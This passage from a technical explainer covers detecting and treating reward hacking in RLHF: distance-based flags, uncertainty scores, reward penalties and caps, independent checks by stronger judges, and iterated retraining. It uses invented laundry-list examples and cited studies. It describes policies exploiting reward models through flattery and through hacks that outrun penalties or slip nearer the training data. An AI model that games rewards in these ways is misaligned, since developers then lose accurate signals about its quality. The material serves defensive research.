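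Developers can check for shared bias by planting answers with known faults, such as the laundry list that begins with a hot tumble dryer, among the answers being judged. If the raters catch only a quarter of the planted near exploits, the 10 near exploits they reported probably mean there were about 40. This correction is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble the real ones. Using raters who did not supply the original preference data also helps. A language model used as a judge can have the same problem. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label hacks by three criteria that a well-written falsehood would not meet.

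### Distance and quality in summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran much of this test on summarization and translation models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They measured distance in the embedding space of the model that wrote the text, and nobody had optimized the text against a reward. Their results therefore apply to ordinary unfamiliar output and may not hold for reward hacks.

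Researchers fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, stories from Reddit, and chat dialogues. For each summary, they computed its distance from the reference summaries in the BBC training data and subtracted its distance from summaries the model had written for a broad sample of web pages. A high result means the summary is more like the web-page summaries than the BBC ones. This relative distance detected novelty well, ranking a CNN or *Daily Mail* summary as more unusual than a BBC one 96% of the time.

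Detecting low quality was harder. Raters scored 100 summaries from each of the four sources, and Ren and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ of the KL penalty). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zero means no relationship. They compared distance with perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

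| Signal used to predict quality | BBC summaries only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Distance and perplexity, percentile ranks added | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| A separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.34 | 0.38 |

With 100 summaries, a value of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Distance did well on the pooled data largely because it separated the sources, which differed in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.70 for BBC articles and 0.38 for dialogues. But distance also predicted quality within the unfamiliar sources, with values of 0.18 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 0.21 for Reddit and 0.31 for dialogues, and it was more informative when the source was less familiar to the model.

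One failure looked a lot like a reward hack. For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". The combination of distance and perplexity correctly ranked such summaries among the worst.

The translation results include good output that looks unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French and scored its translations with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The distance ranked translations from a 2014 news test as more unusual than familiar ones 79% of the time, yet their average quality was higher, at 0.73 against 0.67. For translations from a 2015 set of news discussions, the figure was 86%, and they were almost as good as the familiar ones. For translations of the Koran, it was 94%, and their quality was much worse, at 0.49. A threshold that catches most of the Koran translations would also flag many of the good news translations.

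Perplexity's correlation with quality fell from 0.26 on BBC articles to 0.07 on dialogues, so a large distance was a reason to stop trusting perplexity. When Ren and colleagues let the summarization model decline to answer the cases that ranked worst, ranking by perplexity and distance together left the highest-quality answers at almost every rate of declining. For translation, combining the two raised the pooled Kendall's τ from 0.29 for perplexity alone to 0.36, whereas distance alone reached at most 0.20. A developer with a reward model might likewise get more from using distance to decide when to doubt the reward than from using it to measure quality.

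### Later tests on reward models

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on a reward model that reads two answers together and estimates the difference in reward. When answers are scored singly, two reward models can make the same predictions with raw scores five points apart, so the spread of raw scores is a misleading measure of uncertainty. Estimating the difference avoids this problem.

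Their uncertainty score for a pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a transformed version of the pair's embedding, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is a matrix that shrinks in the directions where the training data are plentiful. It works like a squared Mahalanobis distance from the training comparisons, except that it also gets smaller as the data grow. Xu and colleagues sorted the pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench into ten equal groups by uncertainty. Accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose, and the trend was far too consistent to be chance.

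This is the best evidence here that a distance-based score can predict reward error. But the benchmark answers did not come from a policy trained against this reward model, and when the reward model misranks a pair, it may have overrated one answer or underrated the other.

*RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a test for any reward model that gives a confidence interval with each score. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, and models do better on the test when more of their predictions are both confident and right. The test is easy to run because it needs only labelled comparisons. Confident wrong predictions are the ones to worry about, and they correspond to exploits close to the training data.

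### Turning uncertainty into an adjusted reward

A test also supplies something that a distance lacks, which is an estimate in points of how wrong the reward may be. Hahami and colleagues show what to do with such an estimate. Their two adjusted rewards for a bell curve are special cases of formulas that work for any distribution of possible rewards. With τ as the strength of the KL penalty and E as the average over the possible rewards r, the general formulas are

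τ ln E[e^(r/τ)] and −τ ln E[e^(−r/τ)]

As in the bell-curve case, uncertainty raises the reward under the averaging rule on the left and lowers it under the adversary's rule on the right, so only the adversary's rule is pessimistic.

The invented test shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each exploit's score is three points too high and each sound answer's score is right. The table gives how many points each rule takes off a flagged answer's score.

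| Share of flags that are right | τ | Averaging rule | Plain average of the errors | Adversary's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 6% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The last row is the most troubling because the adversary's rule takes 1.6 points off every flagged answer, although 94% of them have the right score. A pessimistic formula would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who has measured a low precision, at least with a weak KL penalty.

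Hahami and colleagues also show that common ways of combining several reward models are special cases of the adversary's rule. The rule gives the average of the models' scores when the KL penalty is very strong, and the lowest score when it is very weak. The bell-curve formula is a shortcut that can be badly wrong for other distributions. In their example, eight of ten models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one. With a weak KL penalty, the shortcut gives a reward lower than any of the ten scores.

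They derive these results mathematically and do not test them on a trained policy. They also stress that the formula is only as accurate as the distribution it starts from. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The usual training labels add to the problem because they record a near-tie and a clear win in the same way, so Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident the raters were.

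### Penalizing or capping the reward

The treatments differ most in what they do to the good far answers. The table applies them to the invented laundry answers, which score 2, 2, 3 and 4. The penalty subtracts 0.1 points for each unit of distance beyond 13, and the cap limits far answers to 2 points. The independent check makes no mistakes, but it covers only flagged answers.

| Treatment | Correct list (deserves 2) | List with the tumble dryer (deserves −3) | Couplets (deserve 3) | "Great question!" (deserves −4) |
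|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Penalty | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Cap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left out of the update | 2 | 2 | no score | no score |
| Independent check | 2 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

None of these treatments touches the dryer answer, because it lies close to familiar answers.

A penalty takes the least work of the treatments because it needs no extra judgments during training. It can be applied to every answer, and the policy can still earn reward for a distant answer with a very high score. But a single penalty doesn't correct the scores of either exploits or sound answers exactly. In the invented test, the average error of a flagged answer is 1.2 points, and a penalty of that size leaves each exploit overrated by 1.8 points and each sound answer underrated by 1.2. The policy can also overcome the penalty if it finds a hack whose score rises faster with distance than the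 penalty does.

A cap removes the extra reward for extreme scores, which are the least reliable scores for far answers, and leaves modest scores unchanged. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so developers would have to set the cap separately for each prompt, for example at the highest score among several SFT answers. The cap gives all four answers in the table the same score, so the policy would write them in the same proportions as the SFT model did. The hack would stay rare, but the policy wouldn't learn to write more couplets.

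The cap works less well if typical SFT answers score far below it. If those answers score 0 and τ is 0.5, a hack capped at 2 still becomes about 55 times as likely relative to them.

### Leaving the answer out of the update

Developers can also ignore a flagged answer in training, so that the policy learns nothing from it. This makes sense when the score is too unreliable to use and nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

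Flagged answers can still affect training after developers leave them out of the update, because many algorithms compare each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. In one version that Xu and colleagues use, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other answers in its group. In a group with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 4, the correct list scores 2 and has an advantage of 2 − (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = −1, so training makes it less likely. If developers leave the two far answers out of the update but keep them in the average, the hack still pushes the policy away from the correct list. Removing them from the average as well brings the list's advantage to 0. Giving the flagged answers a score of zero doesn't solve the problem, since zero may be a high score for one prompt and a low one for another.

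This treatment doesn't discourage hacks, even when it works properly. The policy may still drift towards them because it learns from similar answers just inside the threshold. If most of the policy's answers become outliers, little remains to train on.

### Checking by an independent route

An independent check can correct a score that is too high or too low, so it is the only treatment in the table that gives the couplets their full reward. The check might be a program's tests, a calculator or a stronger model. Xu and colleagues send a pair of answers to a strong language model when their reward model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and otherwise use the reward model's estimate. The strong model reasons at length before giving a verdict, which makes it more accurate but much too slow to judge every answer.

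A reasoning model can judge answers much more accurately than a reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors of content and resists an attractive style, a leading reward model picked the right answer 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 78.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues got higher benchmark accuracy and trained better policies when they used the same number of judge calls on uncertain pairs instead of random ones.

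A flag with low precision is still useful for choosing which answers to check. In the invented test, checking the 150 flagged answers finds 60 exploits, while checking 150 random ones finds about 15. At the earlier point in training, checking the 105 flagged answers finds 6 exploits, while checking 105 random ones finds 1. A wrong flag leads to one unnecessary check, whereas with a penalty it would take away part of a good answer's reward.

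The check has to be more reliable than the reward model on the answers being checked. If it is right 80% of the time, it will still approve 12 of the 60 far exploits and reject 18 of the 90 sound far answers. That is much better than rejecting all 90, but the policy will keep training on those 12 exploits and may learn to write more of them. A check that shares the reward model's bias toward length or flattery will approve more exploits than its overall accuracy suggests.

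### Collecting new preferences and retraining

Sending flagged answers to raters addresses the cause of the problem, because the reward model can learn from the new labels. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends pessimism when the preference data are fixed, and finds that exploration improves the result when developers can collect more data during training.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) sets out the procedure in batches:

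1. Update a pair of policies using all the preferences collected so far.
2. Draw a large batch of random prompts and have each of the two policies answer every prompt.
3. Ask for a preference between the two answers to each prompt, add the results to the data, and start again.

The batches are large because updating a language model is expensive.

Developers with a limited budget can also choose which comparisons to ask raters for. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much information one comparison adds about a linear reward. Along a single direction, the information is p(1 − p)d², where d is the difference between the two answers' embeddings and p is the predicted probability that raters prefer one of them. If p is 50%, comparing the couplets with a list 2 units away gives 1 unit of information, while comparing two lists 0.2 units apart gives 0.01. A distant answer is therefore worth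 asking about even if it turns out to be good.

The formula undervalues the comparisons that would expose reward hacks, because it relies on the reward model's own prediction. If a hack leads by three points, the model predicts a 95% chance that raters will prefer it, so the formula gives the comparison less than a fifth of the value it would have at 50%. Developers should send raters some far answers with very high scores whatever the formula recommends, along with a random sample of near answers.

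Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the raters. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy on 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a much smaller reward model and a new policy. After the first round, true quality collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from the SFT model, but in later rounds it stayed positive. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking persisted after the fourth.

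Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting each policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, hacks from earlier rounds were hard to undo, and average true quality did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who finds many exploits should therefore retrain the reward model and also go back to an earlier policy.

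The simulated raters defined the truth, so they could not share a bias with the reward model. With real raters who like flattery, more rounds could make the reward model more confident in the same mistake. Wolf and colleagues also collected preferences on the policy's ordinary output, so they did not test whether choosing far answers would have made the rounds more efficient. Retraining also changes the reward model's embeddings, so developers have to recompute the distances and test the threshold again.

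### Choosing a treatment

In the invented test, leaving out all 150 flagged answers stops 60 exploits and loses 90 sound answers. By a rough calculation, this is worthwhile if rewarding an exploit does more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a sound answer. At the earlier point in training, leaving out the flagged answers stops 6 exploits and loses 99 sound answers, so rewarding an exploit would have to do more than 16.5 times as much harm. It might do that much harm in advice about drug doses, but hardly in bedtime stories.

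| Result of the test | More costly mistake | Treatment to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Most flags are right, and sound far answers are no better than near ones | Rewarding an exploit | A penalty, with its size taken from the measured errors |
| Many flags are wrong, and a reliable check exists | Either | An independent check of flagged answers |
| Many flags are wrong, no quick check exists, and the exploits are dangerous | Rewarding an exploit | Leaving flagged answers out of the update while raters judge a sample |
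| Many flags are wrong, no quick check exists, and the exploits are only annoying | Losing a good unusual answer | A cap, or no change to the reward |
| Far exploits share a fault that careful raters can see | Either | New preferences, retraining and a restart from the SFT model |
| Many exploits are near | Rewarding an exploit | Separate tests for flattery, length and factual errors |

A developer can combine these treatments, for example by capping the rewards of flagged answers during a training run, checking a few hundred of them overnight, and using the verdicts in the next round of retraining.

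Whatever is done with flagged answers, the test needs to be repeated soon after the treatment begins, with as many near answers as before. If far answers receive less reward, the policy may shift to exploits that are closer in, and fewer answers would then be flagged even if the policy hacked just as often.
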